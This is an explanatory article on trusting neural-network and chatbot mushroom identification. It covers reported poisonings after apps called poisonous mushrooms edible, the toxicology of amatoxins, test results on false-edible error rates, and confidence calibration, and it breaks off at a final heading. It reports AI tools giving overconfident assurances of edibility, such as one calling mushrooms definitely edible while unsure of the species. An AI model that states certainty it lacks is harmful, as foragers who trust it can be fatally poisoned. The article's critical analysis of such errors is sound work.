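# Trusting a neural network's classification when a wrong answer is costly: the mushroom-identification problem

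## What happens when a forager asks an app about a mushroom

Mushroom-identification apps suggest a species name for a photograph of a mushroom. Each app uses a classifier, a program that assigns an input (here a photograph) to one of a set of classes (here species). In current apps the classifier is a neural network, a large collection of numerical weights that its makers have adjusted using labelled photographs. General chatbots that accept pictures now do the same job. A wrong name does very little harm if the user only wants to know what is growing on a log. But foragers want to know whether they can eat it, and many popular edible mushrooms have a poisonous look-alike.

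In June 2026, a couple from Wuhan, in central China, and their nine-year-old son used an AI app to identify wild mushrooms they had picked on a mountain outing. The mushrooms closely resembled *Termitomyces*, a genus that is popular food in China. According to Global Times, the app returned the result "non-toxic", and the family cooked and ate them. All three began vomiting soon afterwards. The mother gave the boy salt water to make him bring up the meal, his symptoms eased, and he went to bed without seeing a doctor. In the early hours the vomiting came back and the family rushed to hospital. That afternoon doctors moved the boy to intensive care with acute liver failure and hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function that occurs when the liver no longer clears toxins from the blood. He went home after eight days.

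*AI誤指劇毒蘑菇無毒！湖北一家食後全入院 9歲童垂危ICU搶救8日*, from Shenzhen's satellite broadcaster 深圳衛視, dates the outing to the Dragon Boat holiday; the press reported the story in July. *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU* (2026), from the People's Daily health news service 人民日报健康客户端, adds that the parents claimed years of experience picking mushrooms and took the photograph as an extra precaution. In this version the AI gave no warning that the mushrooms were poisonous, which is weaker than calling them "non-toxic". None of the three accounts identifies the app or the species name it returned, so an outsider cannot tell whether the network misnamed the mushrooms or the app attached a wrong edibility label to a correct name.

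### From photograph to verdict

A phone stores a picture as a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers for red, green and blue. An ordinary photograph contains several million of these numbers, as the computer scientist Qian Yaguan explains in *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026), an article by the Hangzhou fact-checking service 杭州辟谣. They are the only information the network receives about the mushroom.

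The network passes the photograph's pixel values through a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers from the layer before according to its weights. Early layers pick out edges and patches of colour, middle layers pick out parts, and deep layers pick out whole objects. The last layer produces one number for each species in the set, and a final step usually rescales these into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. A standard classifier uses its training photographs to set the weights and does not consult them when it runs, though Qian's description of the process as a search for the most similar picture among tens of thousands is a fair account of the result. A species that the makers left out of the set has no score, and a photograph of it still produces a ranking of the others.

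The app then shows a name, typically the one with the highest score. An experienced forager would usually also say how sure they were and how to rule out poisonous lookalikes, but apps generally give the name without indicating any doubt, as the consumer group Public Citizen complains in *Mushrooming Risk*.

The app bases its edibility verdict on the species name it gives the mushroom. Experts interviewed for Chinese state television in *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* (张 and 胡, 2026) say the tool first judges how closely the photograph resembles labelled pictures of known species, then checks its records for whether the matching species is poisonous. A chatbot may combine the two steps in one written reply, but neither step tests the mushroom for toxins.

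An app can get a mushroom's species wrong and its edibility right. Confusing two edible species does the eater no harm. 世界新聞網's *「AI認證無毒」 浙江男吃野菇爆腎衰竭送ICU搶救* describes a trial in which reporters in Hangzhou showed an AI tool five wild mushrooms over a video call. A mushroom specialist at Zhejiang University found that the tool had misnamed two of them, but it had advised against eating any of the five, so neither wrong name would have hurt anyone who followed the advice. The mistake that puts people in hospital is the false-edible error, which means calling a poisonous mushroom edible or identifying it as an edible species. An app that gives only a name can also make this error, because the user will look up whether the named species is edible.

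Reducing the scores to a single name can produce this error. Suppose a network gives 0.40 to an edible species, 0.35 to the death cap and 0.25 to another deadly species. The app shows the name of the edible species, which has the highest score, and labels it "edible". But the two poisonous species together score 0.60, so the scores favor "poisonous" over "edible".

A mushroom may be unsafe to eat even if the app names its species correctly, because the name does not describe the specimen's condition. Public Citizen points out that some puffballs are edible only while young, that a specimen of an edible species may already have rotted, and that the US Food and Drug Administration counts at least 40 species as toxic when raw but safe after cooking.

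### The death cap

Most poisonous mushrooms make people sick for a day or so. *A Retrospective Analysis of 112 Mushroom Poisoning Patients*, from a toxicology hospital in Guangzhou, found that gastroenteritis was the most common illness. The death cap, *Amanita phalloides*, is the main reason it can be fatal when an app labels a poisonous mushroom edible. It and some related species contain amatoxins. Ponnam, Gopagoni and colleagues (2026), in *Mushrooms*, attribute 90% of the world's deaths from eating mushrooms to species with these toxins.

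The death cap resembles several edible mushrooms, including the straw mushroom and the gypsy mushroom, according to Food Poisoning Bulletin, and Caesar's mushroom, which belongs to the same genus. Foragers can also mistake the white destroying angels, close relatives with the same toxins, for meadow, horse or button mushrooms. In China, foragers confuse another lethal *Amanita* with pale *Termitomyces*. The Wuhan family may well have made this mistake, since doctors found amatoxin poisoning.

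Amatoxins block RNA polymerase II, the enzyme a cell uses to copy its genes into messenger RNA. The cell can then no longer replace its proteins, and it dies. The liver suffers the most damage. According to figures cited by Ponnam and colleagues, as little as 50 grams, or two medium-sized mushrooms, can kill an adult. Cooking, boiling, drying and freezing do not destroy the poison, and the taste gives no warning, as San Francisco's health department told residents, according to KTVU's *San Francisco health officials warn of deadly wild mushroom poisonings* (2026).

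*Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues, 2026) divides the illness that follows into four stages. The eater feels nothing for eight to ten hours on average, and in rare cases for 24 to 36. Vomiting, abdominal pain and watery diarrhoea follow for up to two days, and a doctor who does not know about the mushrooms may diagnose ordinary gastroenteritis and send the patient home. Then the symptoms fade while the damage to the liver and kidneys continues. In the last stage, several organs fail.

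The Wuhan boy's blood tests were only mildly abnormal at admission. Overnight his transaminases, enzymes that leak from dying liver cells, rose from 1.5 times to 10 times the normal level, and later peaked at more than 100 times. Deng Youping, head of paediatrics at the hospital that treated him, told 人民日报健康客户端 that the false recovery usually lasts one to two days.

Ponnam and colleagues describe a couple whose case shows how feeling well can mislead. An 80-year-old man collected mushrooms in a local park, and his 72-year-old wife made soup from them. He died within hours of reaching a transplant centre. She initially declined an examination because she had eaten only a little and had no symptoms. When she later came in, her liver enzymes (transaminases) exceeded 5,000 units per litre, against a normal range of 9 to 40. She survived after two weeks of treatment.

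Modern treatment saves most patients, but not all. *Amanita mushroom poisonings prompt concerns after deaths* (Hetter, 2026) summarises a federal report on the outbreak in Northern California between November 2025 and March 2026, in which 39 people fell ill, four died and three others needed a liver transplant. About 10% of the patients died, and 18% either died or needed a transplant. Because there were only 39 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the death rate is wide, from roughly 3% to 24%. *Mushroom Poisoning Outbreaks*, a survey by China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, reports 13 deaths among 1,486 patients in 2024, or 0.87%. That survey covers poisonous mushrooms of every kind, so its lower rate is a poor guide for anyone who may have picked a death cap.

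The delay also keeps the eater from learning quickly that the app was wrong. People learn to distrust a bad adviser when its mistakes show quickly, but here the whole family can finish the dish and go to sleep before anyone feels ill. Trying a small piece and waiting an hour can't rule out amatoxins. The false recovery then misleads the eater because it looks like the end of a stomach upset. Dimitrova and colleagues note that symptoms within six hours, such as early vomiting, usually point to less destructive poisons, but they warn against relying on this rule. The Wuhan family reportedly fell ill soon after the meal, which fits poorly with amatoxins alone. They might have eaten several species, or the reports might be imprecise.

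### Other documented cases

The best-documented Japanese case involved a milder poison. A man in his seventies picked mushrooms in Shimokitayama, a village in Nara Prefecture, on 3 November 2025, and grilled and ate them the next day. He began vomiting about half an hour later and sought treatment in the city of Wakayama. According to the city's *食中毒事件の発生について* (2025), the prefectural natural history museum identified the leftovers as tsukiyotake, a poisonous mushroom that resembles the oyster mushroom and shiitake, and the city's laboratory found tsukiyotake's characteristic toxin, illudin S.

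The official notice does not mention AI. SoraNews24's *Wakayama senior uses AI to identify wild mushrooms gets poisoned shortly after* (2025) relays that part of the story from the broadcaster MBS. The man first tried to consult a botanical garden, found the staff unavailable, and then sent a photograph to an AI tool. The tool did not settle on one species, replying that the mushrooms were either shiitake or oyster mushrooms, but it still said definitely that they were edible.

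In Ohio in September 2022, William Hickman photographed mushrooms he had noticed while mowing, and his app identified them as giant puffballs. His wife distrusted them and put them only on his plate. He ate four and fell ill about eight hours later. The mushrooms were apparently destroying angels, though that identification rests on a photograph his wife sent to the poison centre. He recovered after treatment with silibinin, an experimental antidote from milk thistle. *Ohio man nearly dies after eating poisonous mushroom found on his lawn* (Christensen, 2023) reports the case from an interview with the couple.

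The Czech television channel ČT24 reports that a patient at IKEM, a large Prague hospital, ate a death cap because an app had recommended it as edible. The report cites the head of the hospital's intensive care clinic but doesn't name the app or give the outcome. Public Citizen mentions a family of four in Oregon who went to hospital in 2015 after an app reportedly misidentified their mushrooms. A man in Zhuji, in eastern China, developed acute kidney failure and a severe breakdown of muscle tissue after eating mushrooms that an AI tool had labelled non-toxic. He has since gone home.

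One case from June 2026 is harder to classify. A Chinese user showed the chatbot Doubao some mushrooms from a residential compound, and it identified them as shaggy ink caps, an edible species. The user ate them and suffered acute kidney failure. 星岛头条's *豆包错认鸡脾菇* (2026) reports a statement by a vice-president of Doubao's parent company, who said the same answer had included a warning about a poisonous lookalike and strong advice against eating the mushrooms if they were wild. If the mushrooms were poisonous, this was still a false-edible error because Doubao named an edible species, though the warning is relevant to who was at fault.

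Hickman told a Cleveland newspaper that he would never have picked the mushrooms without his phone, so the app probably caused his meal. The Wuhan parents and the man in Nara already believed that they had found something edible, and the app confirmed their belief. It is unclear whether they would have eaten the mushrooms without that confirmation, but they had looked for a second opinion, which suggests that they had some doubt and that a better answer could have dissuaded them.

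### Why the cases give no rate

The cases show that people have been seriously harmed after following such advice, but not how often. Calculating a rate requires dividing the number of poisonings by the number of meals eaten on an app's advice, and nobody counts the safe meals. Seven incidents would be about one in 1,400 if there were ten thousand such meals, and about one in 1.4 million if there were ten million. The reports are equally compatible with both. Nobody counts the people who threw a poisonous mushroom away because an app warned them, either. The OECD's incident monitor, which lists the Doubao case as *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* (2026), collects incidents and hazards, so it doesn't include meals that caused no harm.

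The numerator is uncertain too. Wakayama's official notice doesn't mention the AI, and other cases have presumably gone unnoticed because their records left it out as well. Press accounts can also inflate the count by reporting one case as two. 张 and 胡 describe a family of three in Guizhou who got the same "non-toxic" result in July, which may be a second poisoning or the Wuhan one with the wrong province.

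Rising numbers of calls to poison centres do not show that AI identification is causing more poisonings. The Czech centre handled 546 consultations about mushrooms in one September and October, up from 326 a year earlier, and its chief physician said that foragers now ask AI their questions. But 479 of the 546 involved only minor problems, and the centre recorded no severe death cap poisoning that season. A good year for mushrooms, or more people foraging, could produce the same increase. *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* (Yang, 2026) reports that French specialists also suspect AI identification contributed to a jump in poisonings in autumn 2026, but this has not been confirmed so far.

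Measuring an app's error rate requires testing it on mushrooms that an expert has already identified. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* describes one such test of 12 tools, in which even the best failed on almost one photograph in seven. That figure includes harmless confusions as well as deadly ones.

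## How often apps and chatbots misidentify mushrooms

In the main tests of apps and chatbots, the best tool named the right species for 50% to 85% of the photographs. Testers have less often counted the poisonous mushrooms that a tool mistook for edible ones, although these errors matter more to anyone who plans to eat the mushroom. In a 2026 test of chatbots, the two best models misidentified about 12% of the poisonous mushrooms as edible species.

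### Two ways to count errors

Species accuracy is the share of all photographs for which a tool gives the correct species. The false-edible rate is the share of photographs of poisonous mushrooms for which it makes a false-edible error. A tool can do well on one and badly on the other, because most wrong names are harmless and because a test may contain far more edible mushrooms than poisonous ones. Suppose someone tests two imaginary apps on 1,000 photographs, 900 of edible mushrooms and 100 of poisonous ones:

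| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Edible mushroom, right species | 880 | 620 |
| Edible mushroom, named as another edible species | 20 | 230 |
| Edible mushroom, named as a poisonous species | 0 | 50 |
| Poisonous mushroom, right species | 60 | 80 |
| Poisonous mushroom, named as another poisonous species | 10 | 18 |
| Poisonous mushroom, named as an edible species | 30 | 2 |
| **Species accuracy** | **94%** | **70%** |
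| **False-edible rate** | **30%** | **2%** |

App A would rank first by species accuracy because it is right far more often, yet it labels 30 of the 100 poisonous mushrooms as edible, while App B mislabels two. Most of App B's mistakes confuse one edible species with another, and 50 of them would lead the forager to discard an edible mushroom. App A's maker could also divide the 30 errors by all 1,000 photographs and advertise a dangerous-error rate of 3%, so it helps to check the denominator of any published percentage.

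### Apps made for mushrooms

*A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023) tests three phone apps on 78 specimens from Victoria, Australia. The researchers had noticed more poisonings in which an app had called a poisonous species edible. They took photographs that people had sent to the state's poisons centre and botanic gardens in 2020 and 2021, and an expert mycologist confirmed the species. Three researchers then tested each app independently. The apps named the right species this often:

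| App | All specimens | Poisonous specimens | Death caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

These figures are imprecise. The published confidence interval for Picture Mushroom's 49% runs from 0 to 100%, although sampling error alone, with 78 specimens, would give a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 60%. The wider interval may reflect differences between the three researchers' results, since an average estimated from three values is very uncertain. If so, the same app gave noticeably different answers to different researchers. The intervals for the other two apps are also too wide for the test to show which of the three is best.

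The death cap results probably come from very few mushrooms. All three percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, which would fit three researchers each testing the same five death caps, with the three apps giving ten, nine and four correct answers out of 15.

An app can fail to recognise a death cap without labelling it edible. Picture Mushroom falsely identified the death cap twice and iNaturalist once, although iNaturalist failed to recognise nearly three-quarters of the death caps. Most of iNaturalist's failures were therefore probably other kinds of answer, such as one that stopped at the genus. Someone who reads "a kind of *Amanita*" has a reason to leave the mushroom alone. Likewise, Picture Mushroom's 44% score on poisonous specimens doesn't mean that it labelled the other 56% edible. The researchers concluded that apps could become useful aids but that nobody should rely on one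 alone to rule out a poisonous mushroom.

Users' ratings did not reflect this performance. According to *Automatic Fungi Recognition*, in October 2021 Mushroom Identificator had an average rating of 4.3 out of 5 and Picture Mushroom 4.2, and each had more than a million downloads. Most users never find out what their mushroom was, so they can hardly rate an app's accuracy, only its speed and looks.

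The more recent test of 12 tools, mentioned earlier, appeared in *npj Science of Food* in 2026 and used more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. iDNES.cz's *Aplikace na houby v telefonu se v testech umí splést* reports that the best tool failed just under 15% of the time. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* reports that the worst failed more than 90% of the time and that one answer was an apple.

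The best result, about 85%, is far above the 49% from Victoria, and the technology has probably improved. But with only 100 photographs, the 95% interval for the 15% failure rate runs from roughly 9% to 23%. Picking the best of 12 tools after the test also tends to overstate its accuracy, because the top scorer is likely to have had some luck with the photographs. And the test averaged fewer than two photographs per species, which is too few to measure how well any tool recognises the death cap.

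### General chatbots

In 2026, the software company Quesma tested the models behind general chatbots and reported their false-edible rates. It combined an official list of mushrooms that shops may sell in Poland with Wikipedia's list of deadly species, and kept those that appear in FungiTastic, a research dataset of mostly Danish finds. That left 55 species, 36 edible and 19 poisonous. Quesma counted the yellow knight as deadly. It was on both lists because some countries treat it as edible, although it has killed people.

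Each model received 1,040 photographs, normally 20 per species, and had to list the Latin names of the five most likely species, in order. Quesma checked whether the named species were edible, inedible or poisonous. The prompt did not ask whether the mushroom was safe to eat, so a false-edible error in this test means that the model named an edible species, not that it gave an explicit assurance of safety. In ordinary use, a chatbot might add a warning to the same name, as Doubao reportedly did in the ink cap case.

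Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, with 64% correct, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash with 61%. Claude Fable 5 reached 53%, Claude Fable 5.1 51%, Claude Opus 5 44% and DeepSeek's V4 Flash 30%. The two Gemini models are cheap, yet they beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are stronger in general, so a chatbot's general ability is a poor guide to how well it identifies mushrooms.

Both Gemini models had a false-edible rate of about 12%. The rate for Qwen3.8 27B, a smaller model that people can run on their own computers, was over a third. Centrum.cz's *Chatbot říká, že je houba jedlá*, a news report on the test, gives a rate of 28% for Grok 4.6. Nineteen species with 20 photographs each would make at most 380 photographs of poisonous mushrooms, so 12% is around 45 errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 16%. That interval is narrow enough to distinguish the Gemini models from Qwen, but it doesn't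 apply to species that Quesma left out.

Quesma also breaks the answers down by species, apparently pooling all the models. The figures below show how the models classified each mushroom. The rows do not add up to 100% because some answers fit none of these groups.

| Photographed species | Correct | Another edible species | An inedible species | Another poisonous species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap (deadly) | 46% | 17% | 11% | 15% |
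| Funeral bell (deadly) | 39% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Fool's funnel (deadly) | 30% | 49% | 4% | 10% |
| Splendid webcap (deadly) | 16% | 27% | 15% | 26% |
| Fatal dapperling (deadly) | 5% | 32% | 14% | 35% |
| Parasol mushroom (edible) | 82% | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| False saffron milkcap (edible) | 29% | 48% | 10% | 3% |
| Hornbeam bolete (edible) | 9% | 73% | 7% | 3% |

The models recognised the death cap five times as often as the hornbeam bolete, but their mistakes about the bolete were nearly all harmless. They usually called it a brown birch bolete or a penny bun, both of which are edible. When they misidentified the death cap, they sometimes called it an ochre brittlegill or a grisette, which is an edible *Amanita*. Fool's funnel had the worst results of the deadly species in the table. The models mistook it for an edible species, such as the miller or the field mushroom, in almost half their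 answers.

Many of the other dangerous errors are also ones that foragers make. The models misidentified the funeral bell as the sheathed woodtuft, an edible mushroom that also grows in clusters on dead wood, and the splendid webcap as a chanterelle. These errors are more dangerous than random ones because a forager who hopes to have found chanterelles has little reason to check again when the model's answer is "chanterelle".

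With about 20 photographs per species, a few confusing ones could change the figures in any row of the table by several points. Pooling the models doesn't remove this problem, because they were all tested on the same photographs and several models would probably have misidentified a confusing one.

Centrum.cz also describes a much smaller test by the Polish website Android.com.pl, which gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity six photographs from a Central European forest. The four chatbots agreed on only one, a young parasol mushroom, which they correctly called edible. ChatGPT identified a violet mushroom as a wood blewit, while the other three called it an amethyst deceiver; both species are edible. For some orange mushrooms, the answers ranged from a poisonous *Omphalotus* to a merely inedible species.

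Six photographs are too few to estimate an error rate. But when chatbots give different names to the same mushroom, at least one of them is wrong, and the testers found that they often sounded sure even then. Grok was the most convincing and the least cautious. ChatGPT and Perplexity added more conditions and warnings, though Perplexity suggested that one mushroom might be a tawny grisette, another *Amanita* species, and said this is usually edible after thorough cooking. The genus also includes the death cap, so following that advice could be dangerous if the identification is wrong.

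### Research datasets and models

Researchers who build mushroom classifiers need far more photographs than any of these tests used. Many of them rely on the Atlas of Danish Fungi, a citizen-science project to which volunteers send their finds. An early dataset drawn from it was Danish Fungi 2020. Its larger successor, *FungiTastic* (2025), has about 350,000 observations collected over twenty years and sorted into about 6,000 categories. Quesma counts 2,800 species in *FungiTastic*, perhaps because Quesma used only part of the data. Each observation includes at least one photograph, usually the place and weather, and occasionally a microscope image of the spores.

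Experts check the species labels, and DNA sequencing confirms some of them, including those of a special test set. An expert working from a photograph can be misled by the same resemblance as the network, and the test would then count their shared mistake as a correct answer. DNA sequencing exposes such mistakes because it does not depend on what the mushroom looks like.

The dataset also splits its photographs by year, with those taken up to 2021 for training, those from 2022 for tuning, and those from 2023 for the final test. A random split could put one picture of a mushroom in the training set and another in the test set, and the network would get credit for recognising an individual it had already seen.

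In one experiment in the supplement to *FungiTastic*, the best network correctly identified the species in 75% of the test photographs. This was a closed-set test, meaning every species in it had also appeared in the training data. In a forest, users would also photograph species that were not in the training data.

The same network did much worse by a measure that gives rare species equal weight. Accuracy counts every photograph once, so common species dominate it. The researchers therefore also calculated an F1 score for each species, which combines two proportions. Precision *P* is the share of the network's uses of a name that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of that species' photographs that the network finds:

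F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A network that recognizes 40% of the photographs of a species, and is right 60% of the times it names that species, gets an F1 score of 0.48 for it. The best network's macro F1, the average of these scores over all species, was below 0.5. A classifier can be right about three photographs in four and still be unreliable on many species that were rare in its training data, including some deadly ones. Quesma had trouble finding even 20 test photographs for a few of its species.

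FungiCLEF, a competition that uses data of this kind, devoted its 2025 edition to this weakness. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025* (Janouskova, Matas and Picek, 2025) describes the task as few-shot classification, in which a system has to learn a rare species from a handful of examples. The task had 2,427 classes, according to *Few-Shot Fungi Classification with Prototypical Networks Using Multiple Pretrained Embedding Models* (Etheredge, 2025).

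Etheredge's entry shows how a system can work with so few pictures. It uses three existing networks instead of training a new one on them. Each network turns a photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar-looking pictures get similar embeddings. The system joins the three embeddings into one. A prototypical network then averages the joined embeddings for each species into a prototype and assigns a new photograph to the species with the nearest prototype. However, two species that look almost the same will have prototypes that are close together. Earlier editions of the competition also scored how well entries separated poisonous from edible mushrooms, with a heavier penalty for classifying a poisonous mushroom as edible.

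Some researchers report much higher accuracy on easier tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Edible Mushroom Cultivation, Breeding, and Classification*, a review, cites a network that reached over 92% accuracy after training on 2,500 images. *Explainable deep learning ensemble framework for accurate classification* (2026) describes a system for poisonous mushrooms that uses 3,600 images of 18 species. A network choosing among 18 species would be right once in 18 tries by guessing, and it does not have to distinguish them from the thousands of other wild species. High accuracy on such a task is not evidence that the system would be safe to use in a forest.

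### Why the figures differ

Results can depend more on which species are tested than on which tool is used. In Quesma's test, the models recognised 82% of the parasol mushrooms and 9% of the hornbeam boletes, so the same models would have scored far higher on a test of distinctive mushrooms. The Victorian specimens came from people who had reported contact with a mushroom, and these are not the species a forager would pick. iDNES.cz warns Czech readers against applying the Australian figures to their own apps and species.

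A tool can also fail because it covers too few species. *Automatic Fungi Recognition* gives 210 species for one popular app in 2021, 530 for another and 900 for Mushroom Identificator. An app with 210 species can do well on a test limited to those species and badly on a broader one. General chatbots can fail because they cover too many. Quesma didn't tell its models which 55 species were in the test, so they could answer with any species they could name. Some identified European mushrooms as one of two American species, the American slippery jack or the eastern destroying angel.

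The tools in the 2026 study did worse when undergrowth hid part of the mushroom, the light was poor, someone had cleaned the mushroom for cooking, or it was still at the button stage. These conditions are common in real use, so a test with clear pictures of whole, mature mushrooms will overstate how well a tool works for foragers.

Many classifiers shrink a photograph before analyzing it, so even a good one can lose detail. The standard size in the FungiTastic experiments was 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 pixels out of the millions that a phone records. Raising the size to 384 by 384 increased accuracy by around five percentage points for almost every network. Part of the error in these results therefore comes from the small input, and better hardware can reduce it.

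Testers also disagree about what counts as a correct answer. Quesma scored each model both on its first guess and on whether the right species appeared among its five guesses. The five-guess score is always at least as high, and it suits someone who will look up all five names in a field guide. If a model lists "field mushroom, death cap" for a death cap, the answer counts as correct on the five-guess score but is a false-edible error for someone who acts on the first name. A user who reads the whole list might still avoid eating the mushroom.

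Muse Spark 1.2 had a low false-edible rate in Quesma's test, but mainly because it often declined to guess. A tool that never answered would have a rate of zero and be useless, so comparing false-edible rates means little without the share of photographs each tool answered. Quesma has since run a follow-up in which the models could express doubt.

Leaving out uncertain answers can raise accuracy in the same way. *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* describes a test of two plant apps in Alberta, Canada. One of them, Flora Incognita, shows no name when its best confidence score is below 0.2, and several names when the score is between 0.2 and 0.7. The researchers excluded 209 images that scored below 0.2 from their accuracy figures. This was reasonable, since a user would have received no name for them, but the figures apply only to the remaining images.

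Some of the models may also have been trained on the photographs that Quesma used in its test. The separation by year in FungiTastic prevents this when researchers train a network on the dataset itself. It doesn't prevent it for general chatbots, which are trained on huge collections of material from the internet, where the atlas's photographs and species names are available. The companies rarely publish the contents of those collections, so outsiders can't easily check. If the models were trained on the test photographs, they would probably do worse on a forager's new photograph than they did in the test, and 12% would be too low an estimate of the false-edible rate even for these 19 species.

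The test may also have been too hard because Quesma's models usually had only one photograph and no way to get a view of the gills or the base of the stem. A patient user could supply both views, though the people in the reported poisonings mostly seem to have sent one or a few pictures. Quesma also tried telling the models that the photographs came from Denmark, but this did not help.

### From errors per photograph to harm per meal

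None of these tests measures how often people are harmed by eating mushrooms that a tool calls edible. A false-edible rate of 12% means that the tool gives an edible name to 12% of the photographs of poisonous mushrooms, not that 12% of the mushrooms it calls edible are poisonous. The number of such errors therefore depends on how many of the mushrooms people pick are poisonous. If one photograph in 50 shows a poisonous mushroom, 1,000 photographs will include 20 of them, and the tool will give an edible name to two or three. If one in five does, it will make 24 such errors. The tests can't show which proportion is closer to real use, because the testers chose the mix of species themselves.

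Not every error leads to a poisoning, because some users only want to know a mushroom's name, and others read a false "edible" and leave the mushroom where it is. The harm from eating a poisonous mushroom also varies by species. Quesma's poisonous group includes the death cap as well as the fly agaric and the sulphur tuft, which are much less likely to kill, but each error counts the same.

Harm also depends on what people would have done without the tool. *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, a survey of laypeople in Germany, found that on average they named two of 12 local species and judged the edibility of 36% correctly. Most of the tested tools would probably name mushrooms more accurately. But people who know they can't identify a mushroom usually don't eat it. A tool that is right 64% of the time could put such a person in more danger than no tool, if it leads them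 to eat mushrooms they would otherwise have left alone. For someone who was going to eat the mushroom anyway, the same tool could prevent a poisoning by correctly naming a dangerous species.

Errors can also do harm after a meal. Dimitrova and colleagues warn that a reassuring answer from an app may lead people who have already eaten a mushroom to put off seeing a doctor. With amatoxins, that delay uses up the hours before symptoms begin. A count of misnamed photographs doesn't include this harm. A count of meals eaten on an app's advice would also miss it, because the person may have consulted the app only after eating.

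## What the confidence score means

An error rate describes a tool's answers on average, but a forager has to decide about one mushroom. The only figure a classifier gives for a single photograph is a confidence score for each species. For some networks and some photographs, a score of 0.97 means there is roughly a 97% chance that the name is right, but the score can be far off for a rare species or one the network never learned.

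### From raw outputs to scores

The raw numbers from the network's last layer are called logits. They can be of any size and can be negative. The step that rescales them into scores is usually the softmax function, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides the result by the total for all species:

score of species *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ))

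Here *z*ₖ is the logit of species *k*, and *n* is the number of species. For an imaginary network that knows only three species, the calculation might look like this:

| Species | Logit | exp(logit) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field mushroom | 6.0 | 403.4 | 0.97 |
| Death cap | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.02 |
| Destroying angel | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.01 |

Softmax gives positive numbers that add up to 1, as probabilities do, but this doesn't ensure that the network is right 97% of the time when it gives a score of 0.97. That depends on how far apart training has set the logits, and training can push them too far apart. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the score the network gives the correct species. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that once a network classifies nearly all its training photographs correctly, it can still reduce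 this loss by raising its scores. It then gives similarly high scores to new photographs, on which it makes more mistakes.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because the scores depend only on the differences between them. If every logit in the table were 10 lower, at −4, −8 and −8.5, the scores would be the same. A photograph that fits none of the three species well can therefore get the same 0.97 as a clear picture of a field mushroom.

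### Calibration and its measure

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of 100 answers with a score of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, for every value *p*:

P(name is correct | score = *p*) = *p*

Nobody can check this on one mushroom, since a single answer is either right or wrong. Testers need many photographs of known species. They sort the answers into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of correct answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of photographs in each band:

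ECE = sum over bands of (photographs in band / all photographs) × |share correct − average score|

Suppose an app names 100 mushrooms:

| Score | Photographs | Average score | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 51 (85%) | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 25 | 0.70 | 16 (64%) | 0.06 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 15 | 0.50 | 9 (60%) | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.06 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.09. The app is overconfident in the top two bands, where its scores are higher than its accuracy, and underconfident in the lowest band. ECE counts both equally, although overconfidence in the top band is more dangerous than underconfidence for someone who eats only mushrooms that the app scores highly.

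The result depends partly on where the tester draws the bands, and it is unreliable on small tests (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*). A confidence score can also have a low ECE and still be useless. The app in the table identifies 76 of the 100 mushrooms correctly, so if it gave every mushroom a score of 0.76, its ECE would be zero, but the score would no longer help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one.

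### Repairing the scores

Guo and colleagues brought the problem of overconfident neural networks to wide attention in 2017. They compared a small network designed in 1998 with a much deeper modern one on the same set of everyday pictures. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

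They also found a simple repair, called temperature scaling:

1. Set aside some labelled photographs that the network has not trained on.
2. Run the network on them and keep the logits.
3. Divide all the logits by one number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax. Choose the *T* that gives the smallest loss, by the same logarithmic rule as in training.
4. Use this *T* for every later photograph.

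A *T* above 1 brings the scores closer together. With *T* = 2, the logits in the first table become 3, 1 and 0.75, and the scores become 0.81, 0.11 and 0.08. The order stays the same, so the app still shows "field mushroom", and if that was a false-edible error, it still is. But the combined score of the two deadly species rises from 0.03 to 0.19, which should matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to eat the mushroom.

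On photographs of 200 bird species, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.19% to 1.85%. In *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification*, N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise 759 kinds of diatom, a group of microscopic algae. They describe the network as overconfident and report that a temperature of 2.12 lowered its ECE from 11.7% to 5.5%.

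The diatom figures are hard to reconcile, though. The network classified 95% of the test images correctly. Because no score can exceed 1, overconfidence can account for at most 0.05 of its ECE. If the ECE of 0.117 was measured on the same images, more than half of it must come from scores that were too low, and a temperature above 1 would normally lower those scores further. The bird result is better evidence that the method works for species identification.

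### Are newer networks still overconfident?

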